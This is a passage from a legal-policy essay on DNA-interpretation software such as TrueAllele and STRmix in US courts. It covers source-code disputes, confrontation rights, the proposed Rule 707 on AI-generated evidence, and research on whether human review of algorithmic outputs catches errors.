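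According to Bove, the government's expert cited a study in which TrueAllele wrongly included people in 0.005% of comparisons, or one in 20,000. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, the expert put the error rate at about one in 146 trillion. Nobody can observe a rate that low by testing, so the figure must depend on the model being right. It cannot include the chance that someone swapped two samples or made a mistake in the code, both of which surely happen more often than that.

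An expert for Anderson testified that software contains an average of six errors per thousand lines. At that rate, TrueAllele would have about 1,000 errors, based on the length Perlin gave in Pickett's case. But an average for other software cannot show that any of those errors affects a likelihood ratio. The defence had hired one of the experts who read TrueAllele's code in the Ellis case, and that expert did not identify an actual fault. The protective order in Ellis may have limited what the expert could say, but Bove pointed out that Anderson never asked the court to relax it.

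Bove refused access to the code because the defence could test TrueAllele without it. The lawyers had the algorithm and a log of changes to the code, and they could use a computer to run about 27,000 other DNA profiles through the program. Bove also suggested comparing these materials with the source code of other programs, but that would not have helped much, since another program's code cannot reveal a mistake in TrueAllele's.

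The best evidence for the result was a comparison in which Cybergenetics ran the same data through five programs from other developers and got similar ratios. Separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same coding mistake, but they could share a wrong assumption, such as the number of contributors. Cybergenetics also had the most to gain from the comparison it ran. Still, a check on the actual sample is more informative about Anderson's case than another validation study would be, and a court could ask a neutral laboratory to do it.

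### Counting the wins

Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues found a nearly even split in the ten opinions they read, but they chose those opinions for their significance, so the split does not show how courts usually rule. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports that judges have admitted TrueAllele after a challenge more than fifty times, in 17 states and five federal districts. Courts have also ruled in the company's favour in all nine appeals over the software's reliability. The company has an incentive to publicise its victories, but Lemieux's survey of rulings on STRmix found the same trend.

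The New Jersey Appellate Division traced many of these fifty rulings to a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, which relied on Perlin's testimony and on two studies he had helped to write. Later judges cited that decision, and others cited them, so the rulings are not fifty separate confirmations that the program works. The New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards". FST shows what can go wrong. In 2020, a federal appeals court found that scientists generally accepted FST, although only one laboratory had ever used it and New York had already stopped using it.

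Lemieux answered that judges can weigh earlier rulings without following them blindly, and the evidence has grown since 2012. Even so, a long list of rulings admitting evidence mostly shows what courts are willing to accept. To admit evidence, a judge only needs to find it reliable enough for a jury to consider, which is a much lower standard than finding it correct.

### What exposure has cost

Courts usually admit the evidence, but experts still lost something when outsiders examined the software. New York's medical examiner lost the most, because the office had to give up a program it had built itself. STRmix's developers have mainly had to do extra work. Buckleton wrote a full specification because Adams had complained that there was none, and the developers now publish a list of their coding errors. These changes probably improved STRmix, and they might not have happened without hostile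 questions.

Courts have criticised laboratories and analysts more than the code. In Ortiz's case, the defence accepted that STRmix was reliable in principle. The analyst estimated that five people had contributed to the sample but could not rule out six, and the judge found that STRmix had not been shown to work for more than five. NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a page from an association of American defence lawyers, describes a similar ruling from 2025. A federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence partly because six relatives had used the same comforter, making the sample unusually complex, and because of gaps in the laboratory's capabilities. The government appealed. Like the judge in Hillary's case, these judges objected to how a laboratory had used its methods on particular evidence, and none of them identified a coding error.

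Apart from FST, the choices built into code have been fairly easy to defend in court, because judges accept good test results in place of an explanation. An analyst who has to estimate the number of contributors in a difficult sample does not have that protection. These rulings complicate the claim by Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues that hidden choices are hard to defend once someone asks about them.

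Courts have also come to rely on developers to explain why a result deserves trust. Laboratory staff testified in Caneiro's case, but Lemieux relied on Buckleton to explain how STRmix works and what effects its errors had. In Anderson's case, the state laboratory produced the DNA profiles and left the interpretation to Cybergenetics, whose founder was the government's expert at the hearing. Bove wrote that cross-examination at trial was the time to raise any flaws in TrueAllele's result, but Anderson had pleaded guilty after losing the hearing, so there was no trial.

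## Who must answer for a conclusion that software produced

Even if Hunter Anderson had gone to trial, his lawyer could not have cross-examined TrueAllele. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution entitles criminal defendants to face the witnesses against them, which includes having a lawyer question those witnesses in front of the jury. A program cannot take an oath or explain its answer, so a person has to testify about its results. American courts disagree about who should testify and how much of the work that person must have done.

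Judges faced a similar problem with X-rays. American courts first treated them as photographs, which a witness who had seen the scene could confirm were accurate. But nobody had seen the inside of a patient's leg, and jurors could not tell a hairline fracture from a harmless shadow. Courts later treated X-rays as images that needed a radiologist, who could tell the two apart and explain the difference when a lawyer asked.

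Radiology is only partly comparable to DNA software. A radiologist interprets an image that the jury can also see, and the other side can call a second radiologist who reads it differently. DNA software produces a likelihood ratio, which is already an interpretation. The analyst can show jurors the chart of peaks, but they cannot work out the ratio by looking at it, and a defence expert who doubts the number has to recalculate it, usually with another program.

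### Analyst, developer or machine

Laboratories usually have the analyst answer for the conclusion, as the person who chose the inputs, checked the output and signed the report. On this view, the program is an instrument and the person who used it is responsible for the conclusion. That works well for questions about the number of contributors, but an analyst who has never seen the code cannot say why the program gave one combination of genotypes more weight than another.

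A developer can explain the model but may know nothing about how the laboratory handled the sample, and often has a commercial interest in the answer. There are also too few developers to attend every trial in which a laboratory has used their program.

Some scholars treat the person and the machine as a joint source. In 2010 the psychologist Itiel Dror and the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin argued that examiners who search fingerprint databases share the cognitive work with the technology. Roth developed the legal side of this idea in *Machine Testimony* (2017), arguing that jurors who rely on some kinds of machine output must trust the machine much as they would trust a witness. Machines are free of self-serving lies and memory lapses, but their programming can still produce false or misleading results, which an oath cannot prevent. Roth therefore proposed safeguards suited to machines,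 including access before trial, the chance to show that a program has given inconsistent results, and jury instructions.

The joint view describes the work most accurately. In the federal drug case, the laboratory set the threshold and the developers wrote the model, and both affected the ratio. But under this view, no single witness can answer every question about the result.

### People v. Wakefield

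New York's highest court considered these positions in a murder case, *People v Wakefield*. In April 2010 someone strangled a man in his apartment with a guitar amplifier cord. John Wakefield did not dispute having been there, and three witnesses testified that he had admitted to the killing. The state police laboratory tested four samples, but could read only 4 of 15 loci above its threshold and could not calculate a statistic for two of them (DiFiore, 2022). Cybergenetics then analysed the same data with TrueAllele.

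| Sample | State laboratory | TrueAllele |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt collar, rear | 1 in 1,088 | 170 quintillion |
| Shirt collar, front | No statistic | 303 billion |
| Victim's forearm | 1 in 422 | 56.1 million |
| Amplifier cord | No statistic | 5.88 billion |

The two columns are on different scales, because the laboratory's figures are combined probabilities of inclusion and TrueAllele's are likelihood ratios that compare Wakefield with an unrelated Black person. Still, the program had produced enormous statistics where the laboratory's were modest or missing, and the defence wanted to know how.

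Wakefield's lawyers argued that the source code was the declarant, the legal term for whoever makes a statement, and that Perlin, TrueAllele's developer, was only its surrogate. When the trial judge asked how anyone could cross-examine a program, they answered that their experts would read the code and they would then question Perlin about it. The judge refused to order disclosure. An intermediate appeals court agreed, saying that Wakefield's "true accuser" was Perlin.

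All seven judges of the highest court upheld the conviction in April 2022, but they split four to three on the reasons. Chief Judge DiFiore, writing for the majority, accepted that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, which roughly means made for use as evidence against the defendant. Cybergenetics had prepared it at the prosecution's request. She found that the code was not testimonial, because programmers had written it long before the trial and it contained no accusation. She also rejected the idea that the code was a declarant, since nobody can cross-examine it. A person had set the program's parameters after reviewing the data, and the defence had been able to question both Perlin and the state analyst who produced the charts.

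That reasoning settles who has to appear in court but does little to address the defence's complaint. Wakefield's lawyers wanted the code because they could not question the program, and they planned to use the code in questioning Perlin. The majority did not fully deal with that plan, holding that the lawyers had not properly raised the argument or shown a particular need for the code.

Judge Rivera, joined by Judges Wilson and Troutman, thought the trial judge should have excluded TrueAllele's results. Perlin had testified that "the computer does the work, we don't", and Rivera concluded that the human operator was an analyst "in name only". Rivera made this point while arguing that scientists could not generally accept a program whose code no independent expert had examined. Rivera found Wakefield's argument about the right to confrontation compelling but left the question open. Rivera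 thought the other evidence of guilt was so strong that any error had made no difference.

"In name only" goes too far. According to DiFiore, TrueAllele's operator sets the number of contributors and can tell the program to run longer or to allow for degraded DNA. These are more than clerical tasks, since the number of contributors alone made a huge difference to STRmix's ratio in the federal drug case. Rivera's stronger point was that a lawyer can ask a human analyst why a peak counted as an allele, whereas TrueAllele's operator can only report that the program calculated that it was probable.

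The case was also a poor test of the right to confront a program. The defence's own expert agreed that Wakefield's DNA was in the mixtures on the collar and the cord, and suggested that it might have got there indirectly. Perlin, who had developed TrueAllele, testified himself, whereas the witness in most trials is an analyst whose laboratory bought the software. The majority's emphasis on human choices suggests that such an analyst would be enough, but the majority also relied on Perlin's full understanding of how TrueAllele works, which few analysts could claim.

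### Testifying for an absent colleague

A laboratory's witness may be unable to answer for the program's work or for a colleague's. The US Supreme Court ruled on the second problem in June 2024 in Smith v. Arizona, a drug case. Law360 reports that the analyst Gregory Longoni testified in place of the analyst who had done the tests. He used the absent analyst's notes to form his own opinion. The Arizona courts allowed this on the theory that the notes only explained his opinion and were not themselves evidence.

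All nine justices voted to overturn that decision. The notes could support Longoni's opinion only if they were true, so the jury was in effect hearing from an analyst whom Smith's lawyer could not question. The justices left it to the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial, because the right to confrontation covers only testimonial statements.

They also left room for dispute over whether an expert may rely on a colleague's report without describing it to the jury. Jesse Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that lower courts are split. Most seem to read Smith as forbidding that reliance too, and the committee expects the Supreme Court to settle the question soon.

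Massachusetts has taken the stricter view. In 2025 its highest court applied Smith to Commonwealth v. Gordon, another drug case, in which the original analyst no longer worked at the crime laboratory. Justice Wendlandt called the replacement analyst's opinion "ostensibly independent". According to a correction in the state's *Opinion Revisions*, the ruling also covers opinions based on an absent analyst's raw data. The ruling does not reopen convictions that were already final when the Supreme Court decided Smith.

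The effects soon reached DNA cases. In *Commonwealth vs. Mihail Lujan* (2025), the Massachusetts Appeals Court held that testimony from two substitute analysts had violated the rights of a man convicted of rape. *Manslaughter Verdict Vacated Over DNA Analysts' Testimony* (Manganis, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 the same court vacated a 2023 manslaughter conviction because the prosecution had relied on substitute DNA analysts whose testimony drew on another employee's work. The defence had no chance to question the person who produced the DNA result, but vacating the conviction does not mean that the result was wrong.

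Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled the same way in a murder case. FOX 9's *Fridley murder conviction overturned* reports that the court ordered a new trial for Johnson Sirleaf, whom a jury had convicted of shooting a man in a supermarket car park. The scientist who tested the DNA on the gun was abroad during the trial. The witness who testified instead had interpreted the results but had neither run the tests nor watched them. Two justices dissented because they thought the eyewitnesses, surveillance video and phone data were enough to uphold the conviction.

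North Carolina's courts have been more permissive. In 2025 its Court of Appeals let a state laboratory expert give an opinion based partly on a private laboratory's DNA results, according to UNC School of Government's *State v. Tate* (2025). UNC School of Government's later article *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* explains that the state's case law treats machine-generated data differently from a colleague's statement. A substitute expert may apparently rely on such data even if only a colleague's notes show whose blood went into the machine. That protects the laboratory where it is weakest, because the instrument cannot detect whether somebody has switched two tubes.

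### What one witness can cover

These rulings create a serious problem for laboratories like the one Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues studied, where one analyst testifies about several people's work. The testimony in Sirleaf's trial was not enough even though the witness had at least interpreted the results.

Courts have not required everyone who handled a sample to testify. Accurso's *New York Court of Appeals Reverses Conviction* explains that the state's highest court reversed a robbery conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the testifying criminalist was sufficiently involved in the final step that generates the DNA profile. A New York laboratory could therefore have its likely witness carry out or supervise that step. Laboratories elsewhere could have a second analyst watch the important tests, or retest the sample if enough DNA remains. Lawyers told Law360 that prosecutors should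 make the original analysts available for trial or at least question them under oath early. All of this takes time, and an analyst who handles several cases a day cannot attend every resulting trial.

Rerunning the software is easier but solves less of the problem. Suppose an analyst who produced a likelihood ratio with STRmix has left the laboratory. A replacement can load the same file, choose the settings and testify about the new ratio, and the defence can ask this witness about the number of contributors. But if the departed analyst deleted a peak from the file, the replacement still relies on that decision. Using the instrument's original data would avoid this, and North Carolina's courts would probably accept the result. Massachusetts courts might still reject it, because the replacement would depend on the absent analyst to have put the right sample into the instrument.

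Smith also does not address the program itself. A laboratory could send five employees to court, none of whom could explain STRmix's code. The more steps a laboratory automates, the fewer people a defendant has a right to question. If a machine took in a swab and printed a ratio without further human choices, then under North Carolina's reasoning the defendant might have a right to question only the person who loaded it.

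### A rule for output without an expert

The federal rules committee has treated the gap as a matter of reliability. Furman explains that the rule against hearsay probably does not apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. If an expert witness uses AI to reach a conclusion, Rule 702 already requires the judge to check that the method is reliable. But Rule 702 does not clearly apply if a party offers the output alone, or through a witness who only ran the program, such as an officer who did a facial recognition search.

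In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close that loophole. It covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements: it had to help the jury, rest on sufficient data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

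The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Many commenters objected to the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated evidence", read literally, includes a computer printout. One submission in the committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) complained that judges would have to adapt requirements written for human experts to models and algorithms.

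Critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports Roth's reply that they can already do so. Roth also suggested "computer-generated conclusions" as a more precise term. Others thought the rule premature, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

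The committee's redraft of May 2026 refers to artificial intelligence instead of machines. It keeps the four requirements and adds a duty to notify the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Furman reproduces a draft note that tells judges to consider whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output.

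The committee chose not to publish the redraft for comment until technology experts had examined it. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that a conference with them was set for 15 October 2026. Whatever the experts advised, the rule could not take effect quickly, because the redraft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away.

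### What the expert would have to explain

Rule 707 would change little for most DNA evidence, because an analyst normally testifies and Rule 702 already applies. It would matter more if a prosecutor tried to present a likelihood ratio through a technician, or with no witness at all.

Even then, jurors might never see the expert, because the redraft requires one mainly to persuade the judge before trial. The draft note that Furman reproduces says that a party could then show jurors the output without the expert. It suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a result is reliable because a machine produced it. The defence could call its own expert or point to inconsistent results, but would have nobody from the other side to question. An evidence rule cannot override the Constitution, so a criminal defendant might still argue that the Sixth Amendment requires a witness.

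The redraft may also favour developers over the experts who used to draw conclusions. Someone like Perlin or Buckleton can explain how a program works much better than a laboratory analyst. But the draft note would not always require an explanation. If nobody can say how a system reaches its results, an expert may instead describe how its developers trained it and show from validation studies that it seldom makes mistakes. That is a sensible test of reliability, and many judges already accept it for DNA software. Such an expert would answer for the program's record, which takes different knowledge from judging a faint DNA mixture.

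An expert's own judgement would matter most for the fourth requirement, reliable application to the facts of the case. In Ortiz's case, STRmix's good record on simpler mixtures did not help the prosecution, because the sample may have held DNA from six people. To spot that kind of problem, somebody must look at the chart and be free to conclude that the program should not have been used on it. The rule would give expert judgement real weight if judges insist on such a person, but if they accept a low average error rate, an expert could meet the requirement without forming any opinion about the sample.

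## Whether human review works as a safeguard

New York's highest court upheld John Wakefield's conviction partly because a person had set TrueAllele's parameters and the defence could question people about the result. When hospitals, employers and governments adopt an algorithm, they offer similar reassurance by promising that a qualified person will make the final decision.

The promise of human review has two purposes. One is to catch errors, since someone who knows the field may notice a result that makes no sense. The other is to make the result acceptable to people who do not want a machine to decide about them, or who want somebody they can question. Review can serve the second purpose as long as people trust it, even if the reviewer is not good enough at spotting mistakes to serve the first. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner named Walter,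 who complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody looks it over.

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted human review as a safeguard without checking whether reviewers catch errors. It let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when they choose a sentence. The court required each score to come with a written list of concerns about the program's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to take them into account. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

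Green (2021) objects in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this reasoning is circular. If a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court needed to know whether judges can recognise a bad score. A score could still reassure a judge who had already decided, but only if a different score would have made that judge doubt the decision.

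### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers must also enable them to stay alert to automation bias, defined in the article as trusting the output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

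These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment published in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Whether the Act will cover a program like STRmix depends partly on whether the program meets the Act's definition of AI.

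The article requires awareness of automation bias but does not directly require anyone to reduce it, so a provider might add a warning to the manual and consider that enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the article as requiring measures that work, since it also requires effective oversight. But many causes of automation bias are outside the provider's control. The hospital or police force that uses the system decides how many cases each person reviews and how much training they get. The Act separately requires these users to choose competent, trained overseers with the authority to act, but that requirement does not mention automation bias.

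Enforcement would also be difficult. One bad decision cannot prove automation bias, but an expert witness could look for a pattern, such as time stamps showing that a reviewer approved each case within seconds. Proving bias would still require knowing which approvals were wrong, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that legal decisions have no independent standard of correctness.

They also note that the Act mentions automation bias but not the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. A provider worried about automation bias could design a system that encourages people to reject its output, even when it is right. The provider would comply with Article 14, but the extra mistakes would harm the people affected by the decisions.

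Article 14 contains one stronger check, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each would independently accept 30% of false matches, only 9% would get past both. Much of that benefit disappears if the second person knows the first person's decision. The article also lets EU or national law waive the second check, if it seems disproportionate, in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

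### Forty-one policies and one assumption

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that called for human oversight of government algorithms. They ranged from data protection laws to manuals for American risk scores and took three approaches to oversight.

| What the policy calls for | Policies | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | A token human approval is enough to avoid them |
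| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | People often override the wrong recommendations |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients seldom improve decisions |

These policies depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, but they rarely cite evidence that people can. Green found that most of the research suggests they can't. London police testing live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, often treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Some policies recommend explaining an algorithm's output, but explanations can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong.

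Frequent overrides are a poor measure of oversight, though some official guidance treats them as a sign that oversight is real. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer overrides 60 of them, correcting 20 mistakes but changing 40 correct answers to wrong ones. The reviewer has used discretion, but the number of wrong decisions has risen from 50 to 70.

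A deeper problem, according to Green, is that institutions usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check it. This is serious when the reviewer has only the same facts as the program, but matters less when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a DNA analyst cannot compute a likelihood ratio for a four-person mixture by hand but may still notice that the program has missed an obvious major contributor.

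In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human review works as a safeguard. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. Some had no AI. Others saw ratings from a program that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" program that ignored both. The researchers told these participants which kind of program they had and warned those with the first kind that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

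Participants were equally likely to follow either program. The fair one reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, because they could still override it to suit their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which is also part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Participants in the experiment may have noticed the bias and deliberately followed the discriminatory program anyway. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and that program was more accurate in its developers' tests, at about 92% against 85%. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the program. A warning about automation bias would not help someone who understands the problem but has a reason to follow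 the program anyway.

### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, people tend first to blame the person overseeing it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her examples, though, the human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down and was partly to blame,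 but she had not chosen the software or the braking arrangement.

Elish finds the same pattern in the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators there shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know, and the indicator they relied on misled them. Aviation rules can also lead to this kind of blame. In the United States, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

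She does not claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on its manufacturer. Investigators had traced the fault to software by the time the press covered it, and the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong. Her examples are a few famous accidents, so they are better evidence of how blame can shift than of how often it does.

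The argument fits DNA analysts only partly. Judges have excluded STRmix results because of how a laboratory used the program, and an analyst who estimates the number of contributors does control that estimate. But it would be unfair to hold the same analyst responsible for a threshold the laboratory set years earlier or for a developer's model of noise. The FST affair resembles the Therac-25 case in that people blamed the program and the office behind it after an outsider found the undisclosed step in the code.

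### When reviewers do catch mistakes

Defenders of human review reply that people notice unusual circumstances that no program records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) argue in *Man and Machine* that when a judge overrides a risk score, decisions improve only if the judge's extra information helps more than irrelevant influences hurt. Both the judge and the score use recorded facts such as age and criminal history. The judge may also learn something relevant that the program lacks, such as that the defendant has a gang tattoo, but can be swayed by fatigue or the defendant's manner.

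Human review sometimes works as a safeguard. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a score for each family. A study by De-Arteaga and others found that these workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval (summarised in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). Another study found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward was 20% under the algorithm alone and 9% after the workers' decisions. The smaller gap shows that the workers were not just approving the algorithm's recommendations, though it does not prove that each decision was better.

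The same summary also includes evidence against human review as a safeguard. After Kentucky introduced default bail recommendations based on risk scores, judges were more likely to override them with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm intervened least often when its recommendations were least accurate.

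Lee and colleagues ran one of the largest recent field tests at a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Showing officers the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even where the models disagreed strongly.

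This is good evidence that expert review can stop arbitrary differences between models from affecting the final decision. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers correct errors, because officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and school records to judge by, whereas a DNA analyst with a complex mixture has no comparable way to reach a conclusion without the program.

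The evidence from criminal courts is similar. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and few studies can show whether the overrides help. When judges give the scores little weight, bad scores do less damage, but judges also lose the benefit of good ones.

Defenders of human review also argue that a person, unlike a program, can answer for a decision. Elish accepts this as a reasonable ground for holding people accountable, and a court can cross-examine an analyst about a deleted peak. But accountability improves decisions only if it falls on the people who could have acted differently, who are often managers or developers.

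Green would therefore require an agency to publish its reasons for using an algorithm and evidence that its staff can oversee it, and then obtain public approval, before adopting it. This process would take time and require reviewers who understand the evidence. A review before adoption would also miss later changes to a program, as New York's validation of FST did.

### Writing down an opinion first

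A smaller reform is to have experts record their own judgement before they see the program's output. This makes them look at the evidence before the program's figure can influence them. Green cites experiments in which this kind of prompt improved decisions and calls it promising.

People who give an answer before seeing advice can still be misled by it. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, some participants who did this still switched to a wrong answer, although the switches were visible because their first answers had been recorded. A laboratory that kept such records could count how often its analysts changed their answers and, on test samples, how often they were right to do so.

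A DNA analyst cannot write down a likelihood ratio in advance but can record the number of contributors and whether one person left most of the DNA. For the analyst who changed STRmix's proportions to 90-10, a dated note would have shown that the major contributor was visible before anyone adjusted the program.

The main drawback is time. One extra minute per patient would add more than an hour and a half to the day of a breast radiologist who sees over 100 people. The note can help the standing of an analyst whom lawyers portray as a technician, because it proves that the analyst had an independent opinion. But if the final report differs from the note, a lawyer can ask why. Analysts who write everything with a jury in mind may therefore keep their notes so vague that most of the benefit to accuracy is lost.

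### Letting the program withhold advice

Developers can also program a system to give no advice when it is likely to be wrong. Whether this works depends on how people interpret the missing advice, and *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested that with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read written cases, drawn from 45 real ones, and decided how to treat patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own standard treatment.

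Every clinician first handled three cases without AI. For the next six cases, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a program's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. The figures below cover only the conditions for which the system flagged a prediction as potentially harmful.

| | Clinicians alone | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
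|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. It restored less than half of the lost overall accuracy, although the remaining gap (55% versus 62%) was not statistically significant. Clinicians' diagnoses followed broadly the same pattern.

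The clinicians may have taken the program's deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though each had ticked a box confirming that deferral did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people. Tiredness could also have contributed to the later errors, because the cases without AI always came first.

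The test favoured the method because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the system withheld every wrong one, along with a few right ones. A working system would have to rely on its own uncertainty instead, and would let some wrong predictions through.

For DNA, the equivalent would be a program that protects accuracy by withholding the ratio for samples unlike those the laboratory has tested it on, such as a possible six-person mixture. This would also return the decision to the analyst, formally raising the analyst's standing, but only for the samples that are hardest to judge unaided. Jurors might misread a missing result, as the clinicians apparently did, and a defendant could lose a ratio that would have suggested the DNA came from someone else.

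### Reporting more than one answer

A laboratory could instead report how the result changes under several reasonable assumptions. Suppose a mixture gives a likelihood ratio of 50,000 if two people contributed and 40 if three did, and the analyst cannot rule out either. If the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect contributed at 1 to 1,000, they become 50 to 1 with the first figure but only 1 to 25 with the second. A jury that heard only the first figure could be almost certain that the suspect contributed, even though the suspect probably did not if there were three contributors. If the other evidence had made the odds even, both figures would make it very likely that the suspect contributed, and the choice between them would matter much less.

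Reporting both figures stops a court from treating one of them as the only possible result, though it makes neither more accurate. A single number can leave out a lot. The two admissions models looked equally good until somebody compared their scores for the same applicant.

Reporting a range of likelihood ratios would take more computing time and add to the confusion of jurors, who already struggle with one. The laboratory would also have to settle the list of assumptions before seeing any suspect's profile, to prevent the cherry-picking that the STRmix group fear. A range would also give a cross-examiner more to attack, because the expert may have to admit that nobody knows which figure is right. In the short run, then, this remedy protects the accuracy of the court's decision but leaves the expert worse off. Analysts would benefit if the figures were close together, because they could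 show that the disputed assumption made little difference. They would also avoid having a defence expert reveal the lower figure for the first time at trial.

### Letting the other side rerun the analysis

The defence has a stronger motive than the laboratory to look for an assumption that changes the result. If it receives the original data, the settings and access to the program, its expert can rerun the analysis with a different number of contributors or a lower threshold and show the court whether the result changes. Unlike independent verification of the code, this tests the choices made in one case, and a rerun on the same program would repeat any coding error.

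The dispute over the plastic bag is the best example of what reruns can achieve. They could not establish whose DNA was on the bag, but they showed that much of the gap between STRmix and TrueAllele came from the peak threshold, so a court with the results would have known to ask about the choice of threshold.

Laboratories do not always cooperate. One refused to change the number of contributors when a defence expert asked, so the defence had to find its own way to run the program. That requires an expert and a licence, and few defendants can pay for both. The defence will also tend to present only the reruns that help it, much as some prosecutors have looked for a program that gave the result they wanted.

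Of the four remedies, this one can do the most for both accuracy and standing. An analyst whose ratio holds up when the analysis is rerun with an opponent's settings can defend it without understanding every line of the code. If the ratio falls sharply, the court learns that before relying on it. A court could make access fairer by paying a neutral laboratory to do the rerun, but someone there would still have to choose the settings.
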